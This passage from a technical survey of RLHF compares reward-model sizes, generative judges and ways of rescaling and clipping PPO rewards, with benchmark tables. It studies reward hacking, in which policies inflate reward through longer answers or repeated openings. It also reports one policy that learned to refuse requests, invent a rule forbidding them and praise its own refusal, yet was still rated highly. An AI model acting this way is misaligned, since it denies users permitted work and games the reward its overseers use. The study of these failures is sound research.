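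The policy trained against the 72B reward model did best with style control. The policy trained against the 7B model scored much lower with style control than without it, so a good part of its apparent improvement was style. This is consistent with the training curves, in which the policy raised its reward under the 7B model by writing longer and longer answers. Answer length stayed much more stable under the 72B model.

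Training with the 72B reward model gave a score about 3 points higher on AIME25, the 2025 edition of the math competition, than training with the 7B one. The test has 30 problems, so 3 points is roughly one problem. If the researchers averaged 64 attempts per problem, as in their other AIME tests, the sampling error of each score is about 1 point at most. The difference is probably not just luck in sampling answers, but it could still come from luck in training, since they report no repeated runs.

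The training prompts contained no math, so the larger reward model can't have helped by grading math answers better. It may have helped by favoring length less. Wang and colleagues found that RLHF usually improves reasoning by cutting repetition and verbosity, and a reward model that favors length works against this. If so, programming scores should also have risen, but the choice of reward model changed them by less than 1 point.

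RLHF can still improve coding. When the NVIDIA team trained a different 8B policy against the 72B reward model, its LiveCodeBench v6 score rose from 56.7 to 67.2, again without any programming prompts.

### Three ways to delay a collapse

Early runs with the 7B reward model tended to collapse. Wang and colleagues recommend three techniques for such cases.

The first is a very light KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001. Since GRPO standardizes the rewards, a KL divergence of 100 reduces a policy's reward by about a tenth of a standard deviation.

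Another way to limit length growth is to change how the loss averages over tokens. A token-level loss averages over all the tokens in a batch, so a 1,000-token answer has ten times the weight of a 100-token answer. If the reward model scores longer answers higher, the long answers mostly have positive advantages and dominate the update. A sequence-level loss averages within each answer first, which gives every answer equal weight and reduces the influence of these long answers. It also weakens the penalty on long answers with low scores, so it could in principle make answers longer, but in NVIDIA's runs it limited the growth in length.

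The last technique, a form of reward shaping, standardizes the rewards within each group of answers and passes them through a hyperbolic tangent, which keeps them between −1 and 1:

$$\tilde r_i = \tanh\!\left(\frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}\right).$$

The researchers' reason is that a reward model's scores are unbounded, so a single outlier can destabilize training. But GRPO already standardizes the rewards, and in a group of eight answers no standardized reward can exceed $\sqrt 7$, or about 2.6, so the benefit must be more indirect.

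Suppose eight answers score 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and a mistaken 20. Ordinary GRPO gives the outlier an advantage of 2.61 and squeezes the other seven into a range of 0.49. Suppose we apply the tanh first and let GRPO standardize the results again, as its formula requires. The outlier's advantage barely changes, at 2.53, but the range of the other seven widens to 0.89. So the policy still learns almost as much from the mistake, but it also gets a clearer signal about the other answers. In PPO a bound should have a more direct effect, because nothing in the basic algorithm limits how large an advantage can be. (The theory of bounded rewards comes later.)

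The researchers tested combinations of the three techniques. For each run, they picked the best checkpoint from before any collapse:

| Reward model | Policy | Techniques | Step | Arena-Hard | With style control | AIME25 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | AceReason 7B | KL penalty | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6 | 47.5 |
| 7B | AceReason 7B | KL penalty, sequence-level loss | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2 | 47.4 |
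| 7B | AceReason 7B | KL penalty, sequence-level loss, tanh | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2 | 48.0 |
| 72B | NVIDIA's 8B policy | KL penalty, sequence-level loss, tanh | 500 | 90.0 | 89.1 | 73.8 | 65.7 |
| 72B | NVIDIA's 8B policy | None | 600 | 91.0 | 89.4 | 75.0 | 65.9 |

With the 7B reward model, the sequence-level loss and the tanh together moved the best checkpoint from step 350 to step 950. All three runs include the KL penalty, so they don't isolate its effect.

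Longer training did not always give better results. Adding the tanh raised the plain Arena-Hard score by 2.1 points but lowered the style-controlled score by 0.8 and AIME25 by 2.0, so the gap between the two Arena-Hard scores grew from 2.1 to 5.0. These are small differences between single runs, but they look like mild overoptimization. The tanh seems to have kept the run from collapsing without correcting the reward model's bias toward style, so the policy had 400 more steps to exploit that bias.

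With the 72B reward model, leaving out all three techniques gave equal or slightly better results on these tests. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should use these techniques only when a run shows signs of instability.

They also conclude that a larger reward model makes the techniques unnecessary, but the table alone doesn't show this. The 7B and 72B runs used different policies, and the 8B policy was far stronger before RLHF, scoring 70 on Arena-Hard. It may have been more stable for reasons unrelated to the reward model. The step numbers also mark the best checkpoint, not when training collapsed, so 950 against 600 doesn't mean that the 7B reward model allowed longer runs. Isolating the effect of size on collapse would require training one policy against both reward models without the techniques and reporting when each run failed. The researchers' comparison of four reward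 model sizes does keep the policy fixed, and its answer lengths are the best evidence here that a larger reward model makes training more stable.

### Prompts that the reward model has not seen

For RLHF, the NVIDIA team used only prompts from the reward model's training data. When they added unfamiliar kinds of prompts, training often became unstable or collapsed, which they attribute to inaccurate or misleading rewards.

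GRPO can make this problem worse because it standardizes scores within each group of answers. On an unfamiliar prompt, the differences in score may mostly reflect length, formatting or chance, and standardizing makes them as large as the meaningful differences on other prompts. Even on familiar prompts, the policy's answers can become unfamiliar as it trains, but Wang and colleagues report that larger reward models handle such answers better.

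The team also removed math and competitive programming prompts, even those the reward model had trained on, because rule-based checkers could grade them more reliably in later stages. In an early experiment, leaving the math prompts in lowered the AIME25 score by 2%.

The effect is milder in PPO runs. *RewardBench 2* includes two reward models that started from the same network as the policy but had trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Their policies still improved, to averages of 57.0 and 58.5, but decent reward models trained on the same collection of prompts as PPO led to averages of 59.5 to 60.7. Unfamiliar prompts therefore lowered the average by a few points. However, the paper reports the best checkpoint of each run, so these figures wouldn't show a collapse late in training.

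A reward model can also give poor rewards on familiar prompts. After RLHF with the 72B reward model, the 8B policy's score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, dropped from 70.8 to 50.1. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reward model encourages qualities people like, which can conflict with a strict word limit or a required format. A later training stage with a rule-based checker raised the score to 90.4.

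For policies that always reason before answering, that later stage combined the checker with the reward model. An answer earned 0 if it broke an instruction, and otherwise earned 1 plus a bonus between 0 and 1. To compute the bonus, the researchers standardized the reward model's score and passed it through a sigmoid. Without this limit, a high enough score for style could have outweighed the checker's 1.

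### Large reward models with the same weakness

A 72B reward model can also make a policy's answers grow out of control if its training data favor long answers. *Echo-N1* (2025), on training a companion chatbot, describes a reward model that was fine-tuned from the 72B version of Alibaba's WorldPM and ordered 98% of its test pairs correctly. But when the developers trained a policy against it with GRPO, and with a variant called DAPO, answers grew to the maximum length within a few steps. The preferred answers in the reward model's training pairs were typically longer, so it had apparently learned to reward length itself.

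A 32B judge that wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict was less accurate on the same test, at 93%, but the policy trained against it improved steadily. The judge also compared each answer with a reference answer and gave a yes-or-no verdict, so the steady improvement may not be due to its written reasoning.

*HARVE* (2026) tests eight public reward models with 0.6B to 20B parameters. Each model compared good answers with answers written to exploit known weaknesses of reward models. On average, the models preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of pairs, depending on the model. The 20B model did worse than some 3B and 8B models on most kinds of exploit, but those smaller models came from a different developer and had different training data, which could easily outweigh the difference in size.

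*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes NVIDIA's next version, which uses a 235B judge to compare pairs of answers. Even with a judge this large, the developers adjust its rewards for length and add a bonus for concise answers of good quality.

### An 8B reward model for a 106B policy

By contrast, for *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Amazon trained a policy with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active per token, against an open 8B reward model from the Skywork family. The developers made RLHF the last of eight training stages because they considered its reward the easiest to exploit and wanted to limit the policy's exposure to it.

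The developers used GRPO with a length penalty that lowers an overlong answer's score only if the score is positive. Because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so is the choice of which overlong answers are penalized. The Skywork model gives the preferred answers in one of the developers' datasets an average score of −4.23, and an overlong answer with that score would not be penalized. Rufus-Air's own answers presumably score higher.

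RLHF improved open-ended answers without much visible cost elsewhere:

| Benchmark | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 80.0 | 80.7 |
| AIME24 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| AIME25 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

The drop on AIME24 is equivalent to less than half a problem. The final model also scored 2.6 points lower on Seal-0, a test of web research, than it had just before RLHF. Chang and colleagues don't attribute this drop to any one stage, but RLHF was the only training in between. The drop may still be noise, since the test depends on live web pages. Scores on two other web research tests hardly changed. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software bugs, the score fell from 67.8 to 65.6 over the last two stages combined.

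Getting this result depended on the choice of prompts. The developers first tried three other options:

- Training on all the prompts from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset, damaged coding and instruction following.
- With prompts from HelpSteer3, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.
- The reward model couldn't reliably score prompts with complicated instructions or tasks for agents.

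They settled on 75,815 HH-RLHF prompts, which remained after they removed examples with missing or broken answers.

The HelpSteer3 failure is a useful comparison because NVIDIA used prompts from that dataset successfully. NVIDIA's reward model had been trained on HelpSteer3 and was nine times larger than the Skywork model, so either its training data or its size could explain the different results. The Skywork model's accuracy on existing answers did not predict the failure. Of the three datasets the Amazon team examined, HelpSteer3 had the widest average gap between the model's scores for preferred and rejected answers.

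In an earlier stage that trained web research, Chang and colleagues also limited the damage from noisy rewards by no longer dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. If one of 16 answers beats the other 15, which all tie, the division gives it an advantage of 3.75 whether it leads by 1.0 or by 0.1. Subtracting only the mean preserves the size of the lead. In a paired test with a language model as judge, the version without the division scored higher at every matched evaluation, with pass rates of 56% to 65% on held-out questions compared with 50% to 59%. The drawback is that the reward scale matters again.

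Rufus-Air shows that an 8B reward model can improve a policy 13 times its size, as InstructGPT's 6B reward model did for an even larger policy. It is weaker evidence that an 8B reward model stays reliable over a long run. Amazon released the checkpoint from iteration 29, when the policy had sampled about 111,000 answers, at 768 prompts per iteration and five answers per prompt. NVIDIA's shortest-lived run with a 7B reward model reached its best checkpoint at step 350, which takes more than three times as many answers at the batch size of NVIDIA's main recipe. Amazon may have stopped training before the reward model's weaknesses could affect the policy.

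## Story-writing policies trained by judges from 0.6B to 14B

A reward model can also be an ordinary language model that writes its verdict as text. In *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024), the model reads a prompt with two responses and outputs a token that names the better one. It can do this immediately (called an answer-only judge below) or write out its reasoning first (a reasoning judge).

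A Bradley–Terry reward model scores each response separately, so if it ranks A above B and B above C, it must rank A above C. A generative judge that compares two responses at a time does not have to be consistent in this way, and it may change its verdict when the responses swap places. PPO could still use as its reward the judge's log odds that a response beats a fixed reference answer. As with Bradley–Terry scores, the reward scale would then depend on how confident the judge is.

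In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used online DPO, a simpler method that needs only the judge's verdicts, to train policies to write short stories. They varied the size of the judge, the size of the policy and the length of training.

### Training on verdicts instead of scores

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, describe the method. At each step, the current policy writes two responses to a prompt, a language model picks the better one, and the policy trains on that pair. If $y_+$ is the response the judge prefers and $y_-$ the other, the loss is

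$$L = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with $\beta$ times a log ratio in place of each score. The predicted preference reaches 73% when the two log ratios differ by $1/\beta$, which is 10 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 50 at $\beta = 0.02$. A smaller $\beta$ therefore lets the policy move further from its starting point, as a smaller KL coefficient does in PPO.

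A response that barely wins counts as much as one that wins easily. There are no scores to rescale, and there is no critic. The experiments can therefore show how a judge's mistakes affect a policy that keeps producing new responses, which also matters in PPO. But they provide no direct evidence about reward scale or critics copied from reward models, and the step at which a policy peaks won't carry over to PPO.

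The effect of reward model size probably carries over. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) trained a 410M policy with online DPO against scalar reward models of 410M, 1B and 2.8B. With larger reward models, the policy reached the same win rate at a lower KL divergence, in line with OpenAI's PPO results. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that online DPO performs about as well as GRPO when both use the same 8B scalar reward model. Online DPO did better on AlpacaEval, but on Arena-Hard the better method depended on which model judged the answers.

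### Judges trained on Reddit votes

The stories came from *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of pairs of stories that Reddit users wrote for the same prompt. The story with more votes counts as the better one. To make the comparison fairer, Fein and colleagues required a clear lead in votes, kept only pairs where the winner had been online for less time, and balanced the pairs for length.

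Raychev and colleagues fine-tuned a 32B Qwen3 model on 21,000 of these pairs and used it as the gold judge. It gives no written reasoning and matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then had it label about 21,800 pairs to train proxy judges of 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B. They trained the answer-only judges to reproduce the gold verdicts through supervised fine-tuning, and the reasoning judges through GRPO, which rewarded them when their final verdict matched the gold one.

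The policies were Qwen3 models of 0.6B to 8B. At each step, a policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts. The proxy judged each pair in both orders, and the training code dropped pairs with contradictory verdicts. The main runs lasted about 460 steps, or nearly 90,000 prompts. Every ten steps, the policy also wrote stories for a fixed set of prompts, which the gold judge later compared with stories from other policies and other stages of training.

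The researchers converted these comparisons into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Elo ratings are Bradley–Terry scores rescaled so that a score gap of 1 equals 174 Elo points. A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%, and a lead of 400 means 91%. The ratings depend on which policies are in the comparison, so ratings from different fits can't be compared.

### Judges larger than the policy

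A 4B policy's peak gold rating kept rising as its answer-only judge grew beyond the policy's own size, from 1,488 with a 4B judge to 1,549 with an 8B judge and 1,719 with a 14B judge. At those ratings, the policy trained with the 14B judge has an expected win rate of 79% against the one trained with the 4B judge.

An 8B policy trained with the 4B judge peaked at 1,736. Making the judge 3.5 times larger therefore helped the 4B policy nearly as much as doubling the policy's size. A developer might prefer the larger judge because it adds compute only during training, while a larger policy needs more compute every time someone uses it.

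Larger reasoning judges also tended to train better policies, but less consistently. The 4B policy peaked at 1,507 with an 8B reasoning judge and at 1,451 with a 14B one. Raychev and colleagues fitted a formula to the average of each run's five best ratings, using all 16 combinations of policy, judge size and judge type in the matched comparison. In this fit, doubling the judge's size adds 136 points for answer-only judges and 116 for reasoning judges. The formula has six coefficients and each combination had only one run, so these figures describe the results but are not reliable predictions.

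A static test might have missed the benefit of larger judges. Fein and colleagues found that the smallest answer-only judges they tried (1B to 1.5B) predicted Reddit votes about as accurately as the largest (7B to 8B).

### Reasoning judges were more accurate but usually trained worse policies

Reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than answer-only judges did at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with an answer-only judge had the higher peak. The expected win rates below are calculated from the Elo differences.

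| Policy | Judge | Answer-only lead at peak, Elo (95% interval) | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to 49) | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 (43 to 176) | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 (−32 to 104) | 56% |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 (104 to 239) | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | 135 (49 to 241) | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | 41 (−67 to 143) | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | 269 (128 to 488) | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | 302 (158 to 573) | 85% |

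Five of the eight intervals are entirely above zero. The intervals only account for uncertainty in the ratings, though, and results could vary more across repeated training runs.

In a separate Elo fit that tracked a 4B policy and 4B judges over training, the policy trained with the answer-only judge peaked at 961. The one trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 around step 320 and fell to 501 by step 460. This is overoptimization in the strict sense, because the reasoning judge's own rating of that policy rose from 1,808 to 1,971 over the same 140 steps.

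By step 460, even an off-the-shelf 4B reasoning judge with only 60% accuracy had produced a policy rated higher than the trained judge's, at 542. Ten steps earlier, however, the trained judge's policy had led by 577 to 414, so the comparison is fragile. Swings this large also make a single peak rating unreliable, but answer-only judges also lead in seven of the eight settings when the researchers average each run's five best ratings.

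Training a reasoning judge for longer didn't always lead to a better policy. In a shorter experiment with 40,000 prompts, Raychev and colleagues used 4B reasoning judges saved at different points in the judges' training. A judge saved after 250 steps, which was 79.2% accurate, led to a better policy than one saved after 300 steps, which was 82.3% accurate.

One possible explanation is that accuracy counts mistakes without showing which way they push the policy. The researchers show that a wrong verdict changes the gradient by $\beta\nabla\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in log ratios inside the DPO loss, with the truly better response first. The effect therefore depends on which pairs the judge gets wrong. Scattered mistakes may largely cancel out, but if a judge always favors the same kind of opening, the policy will learn to use it. The researchers didn't measure whether the reasoning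 judges made more mistakes of this kind.

The two kinds of judge also differ in how they were trained, so written reasoning may not be the cause. GRPO rewarded only the verdict, and a judge could have learned reasoning that works on Reddit stories but fails on a policy's stories. The training method does affect accuracy. Raychev and colleagues trained a 4B judge to imitate the reasoning of an off-the-shelf 32B model, and it reached only 64.7%, compared with 83.2% for GRPO. Fein and colleagues, who also used imitation, found that reasoning lowered accuracy from 78% to 72%.

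A closely related experiment suggests that the judge's training method also affects the policy. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train policies on general instructions, with judges that scored each answer from 0 to 9. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model that writes out its reasoning. Reasoning judges trained only with reinforcement learning led to overoptimization, much as judges without reasoning did. But when the judges had first learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, the policies trained with them received high scores from the gold judge through the end of training.

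Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges are more like the judges trained only with reinforcement learning, because their gold judge provided no reasoning for them to imitate. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and neither shows that written reasoning is harmful in itself.

### Larger policies and longer training

With a 4B reasoning judge, the 8B policy peaked near step 130, the 4B policy near step 320, and the two smaller policies close to the end of training. The 8B policy had the highest peak of the four, but because the policies peaked at different times, the comparison between sizes depends heavily on when training stops. With a 4B answer-only judge, the 8B policy didn't peak until step 450.

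A larger policy may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner. The 1.2B and 6B policies in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* peaked at almost the same KL divergence, but this doesn't necessarily conflict with the new result, because an 8B policy might reach the same KL divergence in fewer steps. The surviving KL data from the story-writing runs are too heavily processed to check this. When Rafailov and colleagues trained policies on a fixed set of preferences with ordinary DPO, the smallest policy, at 1B, deteriorated soonest. No judge scored new responses in those runs, so the policies may have deteriorated for a different reason.

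The advantage of larger judges might also shrink with longer training. The best answer-only runs with a 4B policy peaked between steps 420 and 460, so they may not have reached overoptimization. Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps with judges of 1.7B to 14B. When the judges didn't write out their reasoning, larger ones generally delayed overoptimization and raised the peak, but every policy was badly overoptimized by the end. Adding a KL penalty didn't prevent this.

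A smaller $\beta$ also improved the story-writing runs. With an answer-only judge, the peak gold rating rose from about 380 at $\beta = 0.1$ to 1,122 at $\beta = 0.002$, although 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01. The PPO equivalent would be a weaker KL penalty or a larger reward scale. But these runs were shorter than the main ones, and a setting that speeds up early improvement could also cause overoptimization sooner in a longer run.

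### How far to trust the gold judge

The gold judge was trained on votes on human-written stories, so its 79% agreement may not hold for a policy's stories. Fein and colleagues tested a similar reward model, with 78% accuracy on Reddit pairs, on stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. For each prompt, they took the stories it scored highest and lowest out of 64. People preferred the highest-scored story only 57% of the time and the lowest-scored 41% of the time, although stories at opposite extremes should have been easy to tell apart.

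Policies with high gold ratings can also have obvious faults. With a 4B policy and a 4B answer-only judge, 94% of the stories at the policy's peak began with the same line. The faults were worse in the highly rated policies that Liu and colleagues trained with reasoning judges. One 8B policy learned to refuse requests, invent a rule that prohibited them and then praise its own refusal. The gold judge still rated it highly, and GPT-4.1 preferred its creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

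The gold judge may also favor answer-only judges because it is one itself. All the judges came from the Qwen3 family, so the gold judge and the answer-only proxies might share preferences that people don't have. Raychev and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it.

In a small check, a different judge, a 235B Qwen3 model, compared stories from the 4B policies at their peaks. The answer-only judge's policy won 17 of 40 comparisons when the training judges had 4B parameters and 25 of 40 when they had 14B. Its combined win rate was 52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%, so the check doesn't settle which type of judge is better.

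The check with a new judge suggests that the gold ratings exaggerate the difference. The gold ratings imply win rates of 69% and 82% in these two settings, but the rates under the new judge were 42.5% and 62.5%, with intervals that exclude the implied rates. The new judge used different criteria, which could explain part of the discrepancy. The check compared only the two types of judge, so it provides no independent evidence that a larger judge helps.

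## Rescaling and clipping reward scores: two open reproductions of PPO

PPO trains on the reward model's scores, whereas online DPO uses only the judge's choice between two responses and so has no reward scale to set. The scores' zero point is arbitrary, and their spread depends on how confidently the reward model fit its training pairs, so developers often shift, divide or cap the scores before using them. Whether this affects the policy depends on which other numbers in the algorithm stay fixed.

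### Multiplying every score by c

Suppose the code multiplies each score from the reward model by $c$ and leaves the rest of PPO alone. Only the reward on the last token of each answer changes, because the other tokens carry nothing but KL penalties. Summed over an answer, the reward becomes

$$c\,r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The score now counts $c$ times as much against the penalty, as it would if $\beta$ were $c$ times smaller.

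PPO then turns the rewards into advantages, which are sums and differences of rewards and critic predictions. If there were no KL penalty and the critic's predictions had also been scaled by $c$, every advantage would be scaled by exactly $c$. Most PPO code then normalizes the advantages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation within a batch, which removes the factor. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), which studies a different training method, gives the general rule that replacing every advantage $A$ with $cA + b$, for any positive $c$, leaves the normalized values unchanged.

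The Adam optimizer would remove most of the effect of the factor $c$ even without normalization. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of each parameter's gradient and a running average $v$ of the squared gradient, and moves the parameter in proportion to $m/(\sqrt{v}+\epsilon)$. Multiplying the gradients by $c$ multiplies both $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ by $c$, so the step hardly changes unless the gradients are as small as $\epsilon$, which is often $10^{-5}$. If the reward scale changes mid-run, the step size takes some time to adjust because $v$ still reflects earlier gradients.

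But neither normalization nor Adam can restore the balance between the score and the KL penalty. Suppose the critic predicts the same reward for two answers, but answer A scores 1 and answer B scores 0. A is much more likely under the policy than under the reference model, with a log ratio of 30, while B is equally likely under both. At $\beta = 0.05$, the KL penalty for A is 1.5.

| $\beta$ | Multiplier $c$ | A's total reward | B's total reward | A's normalized advantage | B's normalized advantage |
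|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| 0.05 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | +1 | −1 |

Without a penalty, tripling the scores changes nothing. With one, it reverses the direction of the update.

Gao and colleagues argue in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that Adam makes the reward scale unimportant, apart from slight differences due to algorithmic details. This is sound for the policy update in their runs without a KL penalty, but it doesn't extend to runs with one. In the one experiment where they varied the penalty, a different reward scale would have made every KL coefficient stricter or laxer.

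### Larger targets for the critic

The critic is the most important of the algorithmic details. If its targets and predictions both grow by a factor of $c$, its squared error grows by $c^2$, so tripling the rewards makes the critic's loss nine times as large. Adam cancels most of this increase when the critic is a separate network. In many systems, though, the critic is a small output layer attached to the policy, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Both losses then contribute gradients to the same parameters. Advantage normalization holds the policy's gradient steady while the critic's grows, and Adam can't correct this because it only receives the sum of the two. The developers of Ray, a library with a PPO implementation, tell users that they must tune the weight of the critic's loss if the two networks share layers.

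If the code multiplies the scores after the reward model outputs them, a critic copied from that model still starts on the old scale. Developers can start the critic on the new scale by multiplying the weights and bias of the reward model's output layer by the same factor before copying the model.

Many PPO implementations also limit how far the critic's predictions can move. Let $V_{\text{old}}$ be the critic's prediction when the policy sampled the answer, and $R$ the return it should have predicted. With a limit of 0.2, which Huang and colleagues used, the loss is

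$$\max\Big\{(V-R)^2,\ \big(\text{clip}(V,\,V_{\text{old}}-0.2,\,V_{\text{old}}+0.2)-R\big)^2\Big\}.$$

Once $V$ has moved 0.2 towards $R$, the second term is larger and no longer depends on $V$, so its gradient is zero. A prediction can therefore move only about 0.2 per batch, however large its error is.

In the summarization runs by Huang and colleagues, the predictions of a critic copied from the reward model could start about 7 too low partway through a summary. Because clipping limits how far the predictions can move in each batch, correcting them takes at least 35 of the run's almost 2,000 batches. If all the rewards and predictions were ten times as large and the limit stayed the same, it would take at least 350 batches, more than a sixth of the run, and the critic's error would distort the advantages until then. Stable-Baselines3's PPO source code includes a comment that this limit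 depends on the reward scale, and Ray's developers advise users to raise the limit in Ray if the expected values are large.

### Three ways to tame the scores

Zheng and colleagues, at Fudan University and ByteDance, tested several ways of adjusting the reward scores on a 7B Chinese chat model. They trained on 20,000 ordinary prompts and 8,000 designed to provoke harmful answers, and compared the training curves. They stopped the runs once they could compare the methods, so the curves are mainly evidence about stability.

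Zheng and colleagues' *reward scaling* divides each reward by a running estimate of the rewards' standard deviation, without subtracting a mean. Earlier research on conventional reinforcement learning had found this helpful. In their runs, the curves looked much the same with and without it, and they concluded that PPO needed tighter constraints. These runs apparently had no KL penalty, which they tested separately. If so, this result is expected, since dividing every reward by nearly the same number only changes the overall scale.

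*Reward normalization with clipping* also subtracts the mean, and then caps the result:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\bar r}{\sigma(r)},\ -\delta,\ \delta\right).$$

The cap changes the relative sizes of the rewards, which later normalization can't undo. One of the tested values was $\delta = 0.3$. If the rewards are normally distributed, this cap clips about three quarters of them, so the clipped reward mostly separates above-average answers from below-average ones. An answer five standard deviations above the mean gets the same reward as one 0.3 standard deviations above it.

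The effect of clipping matters most when a policy has started to exploit the reward model. Zheng and colleagues found that the distribution of rewards stayed the same while training was stable and grew a long tail after training collapsed. A cap removes the incentive to move further into that tail, but answers in the tail still get the highest possible reward.

In their runs, normalization with clipping made training more stable for a time. But with a cap of $\delta = 0.3$, the monitored quantities, including reward and KL divergence, kept drifting upward, which the researchers took as a sign that the run would eventually collapse too. The cap also didn't prevent the early shifts in length and perplexity. Looser caps let the policy change more and reach higher rewards in the second half of training. The researchers couldn't use reward to choose the best cap, because higher rewards had not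 meant better answers in their human evaluations. They recommended a loose cap combined with other constraints.

*Advantage normalization with clipping* applies the same steps to the advantages within each minibatch. Strictly capping advantages had similar effects to capping rewards, but the cap was harder to choose, so Zheng and colleagues preferred to constrain the rewards.

Combining treatments could worsen the results. Changes to the advantages conflicted with changes to the critic's loss, and only two of the tested combinations converged. One combined reward scaling with a limit on the critic's updates, and the other normalized and clipped both rewards and advantages without changing the critic. The first combination makes sense given the calculation above, because a fixed limit on the critic's updates works best when the returns have a predictable size.

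The KL penalty made long runs possible. With a coefficient of 0.05, answers improved considerably while the KL divergence stayed close to zero. Weaker penalties gave higher rewards and moved the policy further from its starting point.

The researchers combined the treatments they found most effective into a recipe called PPO-max. It normalizes and clips each group of rewards using the mean and variance of past rewards, then adds the KL penalty. It also pretrains the critic, clips the critic's loss, limits the size of the gradients, reuses few old samples, and mixes in some ordinary language-model training. Training with PPO-max stayed stable for 10,000 steps. Human judges preferred the English PPO-max model's answers to the supervised model's by 62% to 5% on harmful prompts and 44% to 30% on helpful ones, with the rest ties. Because the recipe changes many things at once, we can't tell from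 these results how much the reward normalization contributed.

### Standardized scores and the KL penalty

PPO-max normalizes the scores before subtracting the KL penalty, so a given penalty coefficient has the same effect relative to the standard deviation of the reward, whichever reward model supplies the scores. With a coefficient of 0.05, a KL divergence of 20 lowers the reward by one standard deviation. Clipping makes this slightly inexact because it reduces the spread of the scores again.

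Meta's developers had the same aim in *Llama 2* (2023), which describes a family of open chat models. They trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The reward was the safety score if the prompt was marked as risky or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Both scores lay between 0 and 1, so the developers applied the inverse of the sigmoid, which turns 0.15 into −1.73. They then whitened the results, which normally means shifting and scaling them to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They found whitening important for stability and for balancing the reward against the KL penalty.

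The KL penalty coefficient was 0.01 for the 7B and 13B policies and 0.005 for the 34B and 70B ones. If the whitened rewards had a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of 100 lowered the reward by one standard deviation for the smaller policies and half of one for the larger. Whitening the combined scores doesn't equalize the spread of the two reward models' scores. If the safety scores were spread three times as widely as the helpfulness scores before whitening, they still would be afterwards.

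Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested reward scaling directly in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained 7B policies with PPO on three datasets: web questions from *WebGPT*, technical questions from Stack Exchange, and RLCD, a set of conversations with machine-generated preferences. Their "reward scaling" subtracts a moving average of the rewards and divides by a moving standard deviation, so it is closer to what Zheng and colleagues call normalization. In separate runs, they left the rewards unchanged and tripled the KL coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12. Language models imitating human annotators compared the resulting outputs with those of standard PPO.

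| Dataset | Length before PPO | Standard PPO | Standardized rewards | Tripled KL coefficient | Win rate against standard PPO, standardized | Win rate, tripled KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 128 | 120 | 49% | 45% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 | 257 | 249 | 250 | 46% | 45% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 82 | 97 | 41% | 43% |

(Lengths are in tokens. All the win rates except the 49% differ significantly from 50%.)

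Standardizing the rewards had much the same effect as tripling the KL coefficient, especially on the first two datasets. On WebGPT, the average reward was 0.25 after standard PPO, −0.05 with standardized rewards, and −0.06 with the tripled coefficient. This would follow if the original rewards had a standard deviation well above 1, because dividing rewards by 3 leads to the same optimal policy as tripling the coefficient. If the standard deviation had been below 1, standardizing should have had the opposite effect.

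These results differ from those of the Fudan experiments, where reward scaling showed no effect. The KL penalty may well explain the difference. Singhal and colleagues used one, so dividing the rewards changed the penalty's strength relative to them.

The policies trained on standardized rewards also had lower rewards on all three datasets, but on WebGPT this did no visible harm. Only 2% of standard PPO's reward gain on WebGPT came from anything other than longer answers, so the drop in reward was probably mostly due to shorter answers. On Stack Exchange and RLCD, where that share was 53% and 27%, the policies became measurably worse. Standardizing therefore weakened the optimization as a whole instead of correcting for length bias, and this does little harm when the policy can gain little reward except by writing longer answers.

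### Where the open summarization runs set zero

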